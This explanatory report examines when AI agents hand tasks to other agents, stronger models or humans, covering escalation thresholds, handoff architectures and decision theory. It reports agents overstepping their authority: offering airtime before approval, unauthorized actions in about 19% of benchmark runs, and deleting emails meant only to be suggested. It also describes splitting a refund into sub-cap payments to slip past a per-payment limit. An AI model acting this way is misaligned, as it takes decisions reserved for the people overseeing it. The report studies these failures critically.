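# When AI agents hand a task to another agent, a stronger model or a human

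## What a handoff decision involves

An AI agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by calling tools. It reads the task, makes a call (a search, a database query, a payment), reads the result and chooses the next call, until it finishes or stops. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, which direct their own steps, from automated processes in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. An agent can also choose to hand the work to another agent, a stronger model or a human. This choice comes up often because companies now run agents in chains and teams, alongside people.

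An agent's context is the text available to the model when it decides what to do next: its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. Context has a size limit, and models recall facts from it less accurately as it fills. A trajectory is the record of an attempt at a task, including the reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, since an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no booking. For handoffs, the more important gap is between one party's trajectory and another party's context, because whoever takes over a task receives only the parts of the earlier work that the sender, or the software between them, passes along.

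A handoff is any passing of a task, or part of one, between agents, models or humans. Developers often use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's documentation page *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff moves control of the conversation to a specialist agent. An agent that calls a specialist "as a tool" keeps control, which doesn't count as a handoff there. Both are handoffs in the broad sense, and the agent that keeps control is delegating, because it hands over part of a task and stays responsible for the whole. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), delegation requires assigning authority and responsibility for the part as well as dividing the work, and either side can be a human or an AI.

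An escalation is a handoff to a party with more ability, more information or more authority. Some writers use the term only for handoffs to a party with more authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as sending a decision to a human, an agent with more authority or an external workflow, and waiting for the answer before continuing.

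### An unusual refund

Suppose a shop runs a support agent that answers customers' messages. It can look up orders, read the returns policy and pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. Caps like this are ordinary, and Anthropic includes one in a sample test for a support agent. A customer asks for a $240 refund on a coffee machine. The return period ended nine days ago, but she writes that the courier delivered the machine two weeks late. The machine came in a promotional bundle, and she wants to keep the other half. She adds that her bank may already have returned part of the money. The policy extends the return period after a late delivery but also rules out returning half a bundle, and it doesn't specify which rule takes precedence.

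The agent can decide the request itself or pass it to a billing agent, which has access to the payment ledger. It can also ask a stronger, more expensive model how the two rules fit together, or ask a human supervisor, who may approve exceptions and large refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses refund approval as an example of work that suits agents because fixed rules handle it badly. It also lists large refunds among the actions that should bring in a human.

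### Whether, to whom, when, and with what

An agent deciding whether to pass the request on should consider that the stronger model costs money, the billing agent takes time, and the supervisor has other things to do. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent choosing between doing a task itself, giving it to a subagent whose abilities it knows fully, giving it to an agent it has come to trust, and trying one it has never worked with. Each option has its own expected cost and level of confidence. Some doubt is therefore not enough to justify a handoff unless the agent's probability of being right falls below a level called the escalation threshold.

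The agent also has to choose who receives the task. The stronger model cannot see the ledger and the billing agent cannot grant an exception, so sending a request to the wrong one causes a delay without bringing an answer closer. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents and people work together, an agent that declines to continue attaches a category, such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary, and the system then picks the person or group to receive the case. Finding the right receiver can be most of the work. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) uses three versions of the same eighteen customer-service tasks. In the first, the agent under test holds all the tools itself, and in the second it reaches them through one helper. In the third, it faces six helpers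 who each answer only within their own remit and never refer it to anyone else, so it has to find out which helper has what it needs before it can make progress.

Timing matters because an agent's messages take effect when it sends them. If the support agent tells the customer that her refund is on its way before writing to the supervisor, the supervisor has to choose between approving the refund and breaking a promise. But asking immediately may be unnecessary, because the delivery date may be in the order records. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the choice period by period. An agent that lacks a requirement can search the records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask a human it shares with other agents. In the model, having more independent work can lead the agent to ask sooner, presumably because it can do that work while it waits.

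The decision about what to send along is the easiest of these to overlook. A supervisor who reads "customer wants $240, outside return period" will probably refuse. She may well approve if the note also includes the courier's record and the rule on late deliveries, and if it leaves out the bank, the shop may pay twice. The handoff in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* includes task summaries, the current status, the next action, anything blocking progress and the policy constraints in force. Sending the whole trajectory to avoid choosing fills the receiver's context with mostly irrelevant material, and a busy human will not read it.

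### Ability, information, authority

With the coffee machine, the agent has three reasons to involve someone else. One is the stronger model's greater ability, since it might make better sense of the two conflicting rules from the same text.

The support agent can't work out by reasoning whether the bank has returned any money, and neither could the stronger model, but the billing agent can look it up. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a scheme for classifying what makes work difficult, draws a useful boundary by counting knowledge as spread across an organization when an agent must request it from a person, but not when it is in documents the agent can open by itself, however many there are.

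The supervisor may not understand the policy any better than the agent does, and she will certainly know less about this customer. The agent still needs her because $240 is over the cap, which makes the decision hers. *Harder Than the Task* calls this formal authority, a right to decide that comes from position or contract. *AuthorityLens* (2026) gives an example from a bank, where a case handler can only request payments and a payment reviewer can only approve them. A person or a model could fill either role without changing this division.

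An agent's confidence in its answer helps show whether it needs more ability or more information, but it doesn't give the agent authority. If the agent is 60% sure of its reading of the rules and the stronger model gets such questions right 90% of the time, the agent has a reason to consult the stronger model, which it should weigh against the cost. Likewise, the less sure the agent is about the bank, the more useful it is to check the ledger. The agent may be sure and wrong, which is why calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and how often it is right, matters so much. But suppose the agent is 99% sure, with good reason, that the customer should have her $240. The refund is still over the cap, so the decision is the supervisor's, even though the agent has a very good idea of what the supervisor ought to decide. Being able to make the payment doesn't authorize it either. The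 agent could pay the customer $80 three times, and if the software checks each payment separately, all three would go through. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states the principle: "Neither capability nor feasibility, by itself, confers authorization."

The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has this structure. An agent should escalate if its probability of success is below a threshold, or if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the amount it may spend alone. Only the first condition mentions confidence, and because "or" joins the conditions, a high value there cannot cancel the others. With a threshold of 80% and a limit of $100, an agent that is 99% sure about a $240 refund escalates. (The condition on irreversible actions is arguably about the size of a possible mistake more than about anyone's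 right to decide. The spending limit is the pure case.)

If the supervisor approves 99 such refunds out of 100, asking her may waste everyone's time, and the shop would then have a good reason to raise the cap. OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions only until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. The operator builds that confidence over many cases and decides when to move the limit. An agent that moves the limit because it feels sure about one customer has made a second decision that was not its own. If the agent cannot tell where its limit lies, it is missing a fact, and asking is a handoff for information like any other.

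Experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with other models playing the colleagues. In one task the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent can easily write to the advertiser, but the sales manager must first agree to any replacement slot. The best agent in the study, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, did everything right on one of three attempts. On the other two, it offered the advertiser airtime before the manager had approved it. Five models then read the records of those two attempts, three times each, and on all 30 readings they judged that the agent had handled the day well. In 19 of the readings, the judge described the offer and approved of it, one explaining that "the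 slot is hers to schedule". A second opinion from a capable model, the natural remedy for a lack of ability, would therefore have missed the error.

Across the whole study, agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone with what they had, and 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. More reasoning reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. The checks on holding back also cover keeping secrets, so they don't measure only respect for authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures that respect more directly. It tested four models on 286 tasks, each with a specified action that the user had not authorized but the software did not prevent. The agents took such an action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%)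 and high (19.1%). The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing, and 21.6% in the others. This difference remained after adjustment for model, software, reasoning effort and type of task, but it is a correlation, and agents that ask may simply be more cautious.

### Two opposite errors

An agent can hand off too little. It might misread the policy and refuse the customer, who loses $240. It might pay without checking the ledger, so the shop pays the $240 twice. Or it might make a correct payment that exceeds the cap, leaving the supervisor to answer for a decision she never made, even if nobody loses money. Zhang and colleagues open with a case like this last one, in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and finds that it has already deleted some. The deleted emails were only promotions, but the user was supposed to decide whether to delete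 them.

An agent can also hand off too much. The customer then waits for an answer the agent could have given, the shop pays for a stronger model it did not need, and the supervisor loses time, as do the other customers waiting in her queue. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. A supervisor who sees forty routine refunds a day may well stop reading them, and could then miss one that needs her attention. The agent is not always to blame for excessive handoffs. According to *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, frequent abstention may point to missing tools, gaps in the knowledge base, unclear policies or badly set limits, all of which are the shop's responsibility to fix.

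Making an agent more cautious does not fix both errors. When Barres and colleagues classified agents' mistakes, 309 failed checks came from an agent putting its own judgment over that of the person in charge, and 573 from an agent waiting blindly past a deadline. Not all of that waiting was for someone's permission, but an instruction to ask more often would not reduce it and could easily increase it. The agent itself loses nothing from either mistake, so whoever builds or instructs it has to decide how to weigh the customer's $240 against the supervisor's ten minutes.

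Several kinds of evidence help in judging how well agents make these decisions, but each leaves something out. Product documentation describes how companies set up handoffs, but seldom how well they work. Researchers can use decision theory to calculate when a handoff is worthwhile, but they must get the probability and value of each outcome from elsewhere. In experiments, they usually know the right answer and can count both unnecessary handoffs and missed ones, but the settings are artificial. Usage records come from real work, but it is often impossible to tell from them whether a particular pause was necessary. Incident reports describe the damage when an agent should have stopped and didn't, but omit the many times an agent carried on and nothing went wrong.

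## How deployed systems are built to pass work on

Companies that sell agent software publish guides to passing work between agents, and a few teams have described systems they run themselves. These documents explain which component is meant to decide on a handoff, what the receiver gets and who is in charge afterwards. Most give no measurements, and the published figures come from builders testing their own systems.

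### Before the work starts, or after a first attempt

Before any work begins, a router chooses which model or agent gets a request. Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes a simple one, an agent that classifies the user's request and passes the conversation to a specialist, which keeps it for the rest of the session. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a more elaborate router in a customer-service system they run. A language model assigns each message to one of seven kinds of request, rewrites it as a search query and lists the customer details the case requires. It can also attach a signal, for example that the request breaks a policy or that the customer may need a human. Based on the signal, ordinary code either ends the turn or runs two searches in parallel, one of the company's help articles and one of its business rules.

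A router has less information than anyone who handles the request later. If the customer with the coffee machine first writes only that she wants a refund, the router will pick a receiver before anyone knows about the late courier or the bank.

A cascade tries a cheap model first and turns to a stronger one if the first answer looks inadequate. That judgment may be based on the cheap model's stated confidence, a separate scoring model or a check in code. If the answer falls short, the stronger model typically starts again from the original request and its answer replaces the first, so the operator pays for both models. A cascade suits work in which the first answer has no effect until the system accepts it. If the cheap model has already issued a refund, a better answer from the stronger one comes too late. The stronger model also usually works from the same text, so a cascade can help when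 the cheap model isn't capable enough, but not when the text is missing a necessary fact.

### Control that returns and control that moves

In an orchestrator arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, stays in charge of the task. It divides the work, decides when to delegate, starts subagents with instructions for some of the parts, and combines their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as an example. The main agent writes and edits code itself and sends subagents to search large codebases in the background. Each subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary of its findings.

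Subagents are useful largely because they condense what they read. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a support agent that has to diagnose a faulty product. The customer's order history runs to more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), nearly all of them irrelevant to the fault. A subagent reads the history and passes back only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter, which keeps the rest out of the support agent's context, although systems with several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens in total as a single agent. But the orchestrator never sees what a subagent leaves out. One subagent's finding also reaches another only if the orchestrator identifies it as relevant to that subagent's work, and Anthropic warns that after several such handoffs important details are "often lost or summarized away".

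In a peer handoff, control moves to the receiver and does not return automatically. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains how this works in its Agents SDK, a widely used toolkit. Each possible receiver appears to the model as a tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent", and the model hands off by calling it. The model therefore decides whether to hand off, though the developer can switch a handoff off while the system is running or make the model give a reason when it escalates. The receiver sees the entire conversation unless the developer installs a filter. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls from the history. Because a handoff is itself a tool call, a filter like this could also remove the sender's reason. The JavaScript version separates the older history from what the agent has produced in the current turn, so a developer can cut one and keep the other.

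The receiver then talks to the user directly. It can return the conversation only if it has a handoff of its own, and in OpenAI's sample code neither of the two specialists has one. Docker's toolkit provides both arrangements as separate tools, one that collects a result from another agent and one that gives the other agent the session. OpenAI advises developers to choose by asking which agent should be responsible for the final answer. It also advises starting with a single agent and splitting the work only when the next stage needs different instructions, tools or policies.

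### The refund in both arrangements

Suppose the shop uses an orchestrator. The support agent keeps the conversation, asks one subagent to look up the order, and asks the billing agent, as another subagent, to check the payment ledger. In the sample code in Anthropic's guide, the support agent receives an order summary containing only the order's number, status and purchase date. The case depends on the delivery date, but with that summary the agent would have only the customer's word that the machine arrived late. The code is just an illustration, and a real shop would include more, but someone still has to choose the fields before the customer writes.

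The ledger check can also go wrong if the support agent asks only whether the shop has refunded the order. The billing agent may correctly answer no, even though the bank has already taken part of the money back. The billing agent hasn't read the customer's remark about her bank, so it has no reason to look for this unless the support agent mentions the remark.

Now suppose that the support agent transfers the conversation to the billing agent, which can also make payments. The billing agent can read the remark about the bank, so that problem disappears. But if a filter has removed the tool calls, the courier's record is missing, and the billing agent has to look it up again or trust the support agent's statement that the delivery was late. The billing agent may also have no $100 cap if the shop wrote the cap into the support agent's instructions, because the billing agent has its own. The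 shop can prevent this by enforcing the cap in the payment software, where it applies to every agent. It's harder to make sure that someone deals with the half-returned bundle, because the support agent is no longer involved and the billing agent may stop once it has settled the payment.

### Anthropic's five patterns

The orchestrator is one of five arrangements that Anthropic described in April 2026. They differ in who, if anyone, decides whether to hand off a task.

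| Pattern | What starts a handoff | What the receiver gets | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-verifier | The generator finishes a draft, or the verifier rejects one | The draft, or feedback on it | The verifier, up to a limit on attempts |
| Orchestrator-subagent | The orchestrator picks out a part to delegate | An instruction for one limited job | The orchestrator |
| Agent teams | A worker takes a task from a shared queue | A long assignment | Each worker for its own task, under a coordinator |
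| Message bus | An agent publishes an event, and a router delivers it | The event | No single agent |
| Shared state | An agent finds something relevant in a common store | Whatever the others have written there | Nobody, until a stopping rule ends the work |

Generator-verifier is the only one of the five for which Anthropic mentions escalation to a human. If the verifier is still rejecting drafts when the attempts run out, the system can bring in a person or return the best draft with caveats. Escalation depends on the number of attempts, so nobody has to recognize that the task is too hard. The verifier needs explicit criteria, because a verifier told only to check whether a draft is good will approve whatever it gets. In Anthropic's example, the verifier checks whether a reply deals with every issue the customer raised. That check might well catch a reply that ignored the bank.

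Workers in an agent team keep their context from one assignment to the next, so a worker that has handled one part of a codebase needs less explanation for its next task there. But workers can't easily see each other's work, and two of them may make incompatible changes to the same file.

With a message bus, a router, not the sender, chooses which agent receives each message. In Anthropic's example, one agent sorts security alerts, and the router delivers network alerts to one investigating agent and alerts about stolen credentials to another. If the router misclassifies or drops an alert, the alert goes unhandled without causing a crash. With shared state, there is no router to fail, but two agents can keep answering each other's notes indefinitely. Anthropic therefore recommends a time limit, a rule that stops the work after several rounds without new findings, or an agent that decides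 when the answer is good enough.

Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator in most cases. It bases this advice on its work with customers and reports no measurements comparing the five options.

### A cheap model that asks for advice

A system can also put the weaker model in charge. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheaper model, the executor, that carries out a task from start to finish and consults a stronger model when it reaches a decision it cannot reasonably make alone.

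According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor decides when to ask for advice, but its call contains no question. The server sends the advisor the entire transcript, including the instructions, the tool results and whatever the executor has just written. The executor therefore can't leave out anything important, but an expensive model has to read everything. The advisor has no tools. It returns a plan or a correction, usually 400 to 700 tokens long, and the executor carries on with the task.

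If a call to the advisor fails, for instance because the service is overloaded, the executor continues without advice. This is sensible when the advisor only gives a second opinion, but it would be a serious fault if the executor needed the advisor's approval to proceed.

According to this page, executors tend to ask too rarely, especially on coding tasks. When Anthropic tested a reminder for executors that had not asked by their second turn, pass rates rose by about 7 percentage points with Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The reminder made no measurable difference with the mid-sized Sonnet models and slightly lowered pass rates with the larger Opus models.

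Anthropic also tried instructions with a fixed rule that the executor must consult the advisor before its first change to a file, however small. In the wording of the instructions, this is "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". With Haiku, a close variant raised coding pass rates by about 7.5 points over the built-in guidance but lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a test of reading web pages. With Opus, similar instructions raised pass rates by 7 to 10 points on tasks where the model had been consulting the advisor too rarely. They also led it to ask when there was nothing to plan, and the overall effect on a mixed workload was close to zero. The instructions also contained other advice, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the rule. But they suggest that a rule helps most where the model's own judgment about when to ask is poor, and that it can do harm elsewhere.

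### Rules and judgment in escalating to a human

Builders face the same choice when the receiver is a person. A fixed rule sends certain cases to a human regardless of the model's assessment. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a proposed standard for work between people and agents, contains a sample rule of this kind. While an agent is on trial, a human reviews everything it produces. Once it is in normal use, a human fully reviews any task marked as high or critical in importance, however confident the agent is. For other tasks, a confidence below 0.70 leads to a full review and one from 0.70 to 0.85 to a spot check. Above that, the system either samples tasks for review or skips review.

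On ordinary tasks, though, the rule depends on the model's self-reported confidence score. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* leaves it to the operator to calibrate that score. If the model is overconfident, the mistakes it is confident about would escape review.

If escalation depends on the model's judgment alone, as it can in OpenAI's toolkit, the model may call a human or an escalation agent over something that no rule covers, such as the customer's aside about her bank. It may also miss the aside, so the shop has no guarantee that it will escalate.

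Wu and colleagues combine the two. The router can signal that a customer needs a human. So can a later stage, in which the same language model, under different instructions, reads the search results and chooses between answering, asking the customer a question and handing off. Ordinary code then decides whether the escalation is appropriate. It tracks the clarifying questions and requests for a handoff so far, and it resets this record when the customer changes the subject. One message that mentions a human is therefore not enough to settle the matter. The code also limits how many clarifying questions the model can ask, which stops it from putting off a handoff with one question after another. (Claude Code's automatic approval check likewise places a separate decision between what an agent wants to do and the action.)

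A gate like this could hold back a customer who needs a person or let through a case the agent could have finished. Wu and colleagues treat the thresholds as settings for the operator to adjust, and their tests don't show how often either error occurs. In a review after launch, they judged 89.52% of the new system's results correct, against 79.00% for an older system that only searched the help articles. They have not finished labelling whether the system chose the right action each time, so the improvement could come almost entirely from better answers, with handoffs no better than before.

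### What the human receives, and what happens if nobody answers

When Wu and colleagues' system hands a conversation to a support worker, the worker sees the customer's latest message, the relevant part of the conversation and the answer the agent tried to give. A panel alongside shows the help articles and business rules the agent found. This lets the worker see what the agent got wrong as well as what the customer wants. The worker can also mark the correct article, and the company uses these marks to improve the search.

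A supervisor with a queue needs something shorter. For the coffee machine, a good escalation message might read:

> Please approve or refuse a $240 refund, which is over my $100 limit. The return period ended nine days ago, but the courier's record confirms that the machine arrived two weeks late, and the policy extends the period in such cases. The policy also rules out returning half a bundle, which is what the customer wants to do. She thinks her bank may have returned part of the money already, but I have not checked the ledger. I have not promised her anything.

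The supervisor learns at once what she has to decide and why the decision is hers. The last two sentences are the ones an agent is most likely to omit, since they report things it hasn't done, but without them she could approve a double payment or assume that the customer is already expecting the money. (It would be better still to ask the billing agent before writing to her.)

CHAP's example of a handoff includes a similar warning. One support desk shift passes three tickets to the next, and one of them comes with a reply drafted by an agent. The outgoing shift leader notes that the draft quotes an outdated shipping policy and shouldn't be approved as it stands. The incoming shift must accept the tickets before they change hands, so someone is always responsible for them. OpenAI's handoff has no acceptance step, so the conversation moves as soon as the sender calls the tool.

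CHAP also records an agent's refusal to decide as a declared abstention, which opens an escalation. This distinguishes the refusal from a timeout, a crash or an unsure answer, which can look alike in an ordinary log. The distinction matters because a crash needs a repair, while an abstention needs a person with the right knowledge or authority.

For smaller doubts, CHAP lets an agent ask a question with a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody replies. A support agent might do this when a customer with two open orders asks to cancel "my order". In another example, an agent that answers employees' questions asks the personnel department whether parental leave follows the same rules for adoption as for birth. The possible answers are yes, no and case by case, which is the default.

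If the default were yes, a personnel department too busy to read its messages would be setting leave policy without meaning to. Likewise, if the support agent asks the supervisor about the $240, the default has to be not to pay, because otherwise her silence would count as the approval that the cap requires. In CHAP's example the agent supplies the default itself, so an operator should probably set it in advance for any question about a limit on the agent's authority.

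CHAP is still a draft. Two versions of the software pass the same technical tests, which shows that developers can build it. Its designers list trials in real organizations as future work, and they acknowledge that structured reviews could overburden people and encourage them to approve work mechanically.

### Passing on authority and responsibility

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues, argues that authority, responsibility and accountability must all pass along with the task. In the shop, the billing agent would need the right to read the ledger, a clear duty to check for a returned payment, and an obligation to answer for its findings.

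An agent that delegates work remains responsible for it. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, then C answers to B, and B answers to A for everything, including C's mistakes. B has to check C's work. A checks B's own part and confirms that B verified C's.

Each handoff should carry less authority than the one before. A support agent that needs one ledger entry would give the billing agent permission to read only that entry, and for high-stakes work the permission would expire when the task ends. In a toolkit like OpenAI's, by contrast, the developer usually gives each agent its tools beforehand, so the billing agent has the same powers whatever the request.

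When a delegated task fails, the response should depend on whether anyone can undo the damage. The system can automatically give a failed search to another agent, but if an important and irreversible task fails, it should stop the work or bring in a human. For long chains, the paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

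Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to delegate part of a task only if someone can verify the result, and to divide it further if nobody can. This works well for code that has tests, but it's less convincing for a question such as whether a customer deserves an exception, since the smaller questions inside it may require just as much judgment. The researchers accept that subjective tasks usually need a human to specify what counts as good.

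The paper tests none of these proposals. The case for narrow permissions is still fairly strong, because it applies a long-established principle of computer security. Much of the rest is speculative, including markets in which agents bid for tasks, automatic contracts that hold deposits and penalize failure, and public records of each agent's reputation. The paper points out that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs, and that a task could be passed back and forth between barely qualified agents. The liability firebreak is also limited because an AI agent has no money of its own to lose, so its promise to accept full liability is worth only as much as the commitment of the company that runs it.

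Tomašev and colleagues warn against involving people merely to absorb liability for outcomes they don't meaningfully control. Doing so is tempting because a human at the end of the chain can lose a job or a reputation. The supervisor would have liability without meaningful control if each of her forty daily refund requests arrived as a single line with an "approve" button.

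## Theory: when handing off costs less than carrying on

Under CHAP's rule, a human fully reviews an ordinary task if the agent's confidence is below 0.70. Someone has to choose the numbers in rules like this, and decision theory offers a way to calculate them from the cost of a mistake and the cost of a handoff. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to tell whether its assumptions hold.

### The basic rule

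Suppose a customer asks the shop's support agent for a $50 refund. This is under the agent's $100 cap, so the agent may decide alone. Wrongly approving or refusing the refund costs the shop $50, and asking the supervisor costs $5 of her time. For now, assume she is always right.

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a handoff. If the agent carries on, it makes an error with probability 1 − p, so carrying on costs (1 − p)L on average. A handoff costs c. The handoff is cheaper when c is less than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

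> p < 1 − c/L

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a handoff costs $5 (c) and a mistake costs $50 (L), the threshold is 0.90. An agent that is 95% sure should decide alone, because carrying on would lose it $2.50 on average, less than the $5 handoff. At 80% sure, the average loss rises to $10, so it should hand off. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a mistake cost $500 and a handoff still cost $5, the threshold would be 0.99. If a handoff cost as much as a mistake, the agent should never hand off.

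The idea goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied character-reading machines that could reject an unclear character instead of guessing. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, summarize this "reject option" as a rule: if an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. At exactly that threshold, both choices have the same expected cost, so either will do, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out.

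In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the rule to language models that can either act on a decision or pass it to a human. They prove that 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimizes the expected cost, provided the agent's confidence is calibrated. They also prove that a constant bias in confidence raises the cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

An agent that is overconfident by 0.10 can lose the most on refund requests of a kind that it gets right 80% of the time. It estimates its chance of being right at 0.90, which is exactly the threshold, so carrying on appears to cost $5, the same as asking. If it carries on, it actually costs the shop $10 on average, $5 more than asking. On requests it gets right 85% of the time, the avoidable loss is $2.50. On requests it gets right 70% of the time, it estimates 0.80 and asks anyway, so the bias does no harm. An agent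 that is underconfident by 0.10 can waste almost as much by asking about requests it is nearly certain to get right.

If the bias is the same across all cases, the operator can cancel it by moving the threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a practical way to do this for content moderation. The researchers calculate the cost of human review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, compare it with the cost of an undetected mistake, and choose the threshold on a separate set of cases with known answers. This works even if the confidence scores aren't accurate probabilities, as long as higher scores go with better answers. But a single threshold can't correct an agent that is overconfident about one kind of case and underconfident about another, as some current models are.

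### A receiver who can be wrong

The supervisor will sometimes make mistakes too. If she is right with probability q, a handoff costs c plus the average cost of her errors, which is (1 − q)L. Handing off is then the cheaper choice when

> p < q − c/L

With q = 0.95 and the same costs as before, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. An agent that is 87% sure should now decide alone, since on average carrying on costs $6.50 and a handoff costs $7.50. If the supervisor were right only 80% of the time, the threshold would be 0.70.

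*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) called this approach "learning to defer" and presented it as a generalization of the reject option. With the reject option, a system rejects any case it is unsure about, and each rejection carries a fixed penalty. Learning to defer instead counts the receiver's own errors case by case. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment, but the doctor who would take over is even worse at it, so the model should answer despite its doubts. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest.

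The relevant q is the receiver's chance of being right on this particular case. A supervisor who is right about 95% of refunds may be right about very few disputes over foreign bank transfers, and an agent that uses her average for q will send her disputes she can't settle.

Mozannar and Sontag prove the corresponding rule for when a handoff carries no penalty, which is that the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also show that the model that is most accurate alone may not be the best one to pair with an expert. If the expert excels at one group of cases, a model with limited capacity does better by specializing in the others. For instance, a shop that always sends billing questions to a specialist gains little from a support agent that is fairly good at billing.

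### When the human may not answer

Asking a short question can take much less effort than handing over a whole decision. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out when a program should ask rather than act or do nothing. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Its best choice was to do nothing if the probability was below a lower threshold, fill in an appointment if it was above a higher one, and ask the user if it was in between.

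Suppose an unwanted appointment costs 10, a missed one costs 4 and a question costs 1. Doing nothing is cheapest when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 0.25, acting is cheapest above 0.90, and asking is cheapest in between. If the user is busy and a question costs 2, LookOut should ask only between 0.50 and 0.80. Horvitz allowed the costs to vary with the user's attention in this way.

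If the user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited a while and then withdrew, which did little harm because the user could still open the calendar. Silence does more harm when other people are waiting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports this problem with software assistants that the researchers ran for a research group in 2000. One of an assistant's jobs was to tell colleagues whether its user would attend a meeting. An early version asked the user and waited indefinitely for an answer while the colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

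Scerri and colleagues concluded that before an agent asks for a decision, it should plan what it will do if nobody replies. They write H(5)A for a plan in which the agent asks the human, waits five minutes and then decides alone. A plan can also include an action that allows more time for a reply, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. To compare plans, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, and how quickly the harm from waiting grows.

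The refund shows how much this can matter. Suppose the supervisor replies in time with probability r, and otherwise the agent decides alone. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, asking is worthwhile only if

> r(q − p) > c/L

If an agent is 80% sure and its supervisor is right 95% of the time, the agent should ask her only if r, the share of requests she answers in time, is more than two thirds. If she answers only 60% in time, the agent should decide alone, although under the simpler formula it would ask. This calculation applies only to decisions the agent is allowed to make.

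### Deciding while the work is under way

An agent often has to decide whether to hand off a task partway through, when finishing it would also use resources and the agent may soon have a better idea of whether it will succeed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) extends the rule to this situation. In its setup, a small "junior" model can pass a task to a larger "senior" model at any point while writing its answer.

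Suppose n steps remain and each costs k. Finishing alone then costs nk + (1 − p)L on average, and a handoff costs c + (1 − q)L as before. Handing off is cheaper when

> p < q − c/L + nk/L

If each step costs 10 cents and 20 steps remain, the last term adds 0.04, and the threshold is 0.89. The threshold falls to 0.85 as the agent approaches the end. Money already spent doesn't appear in the formula because neither choice can recover it.

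This formula compares handing off now with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding. Suppose the agent is 70% sure about a refund. Finishing alone would cost $15 on average and a handoff $7.50. For 10 cents, it can first look up the courier's record, which is equally likely to raise its chance of being right to 98% or lower it to 42%. At 98% it should decide alone, at an average cost of $1, and at 42% it should hand off, for $7.50. Including the lookup, checking first therefore costs $4.35 on average, much less than an immediate handoff.

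On average, the record leaves the agent's confidence where it started, since the average of 0.98 and 0.42 is 0.70. The record is still useful because the agent will act differently depending on what it finds. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which has value even if nobody can predict whether the stock will rise.

To find the best policy, Shaikh works backwards from the last step. There the agent can only answer or hand off, so the cheaper choice is easy to calculate for every possible value of p. One step earlier, the agent compares a handoff with the cost of one more step plus the average cost of whatever it would do next. If V(t, p) is the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, then

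> V(t, p) = the smaller of c + (1 − q)L and k + the average of V(t + 1, p′)

where p′ is the agent's probability of being right after the next step. Shaikh proves that the best policy has one threshold at each step. A higher p now makes a high p′ more likely, so continuing gets cheaper as p rises, while a handoff costs the same whatever p is. The two costs can therefore change places only once.

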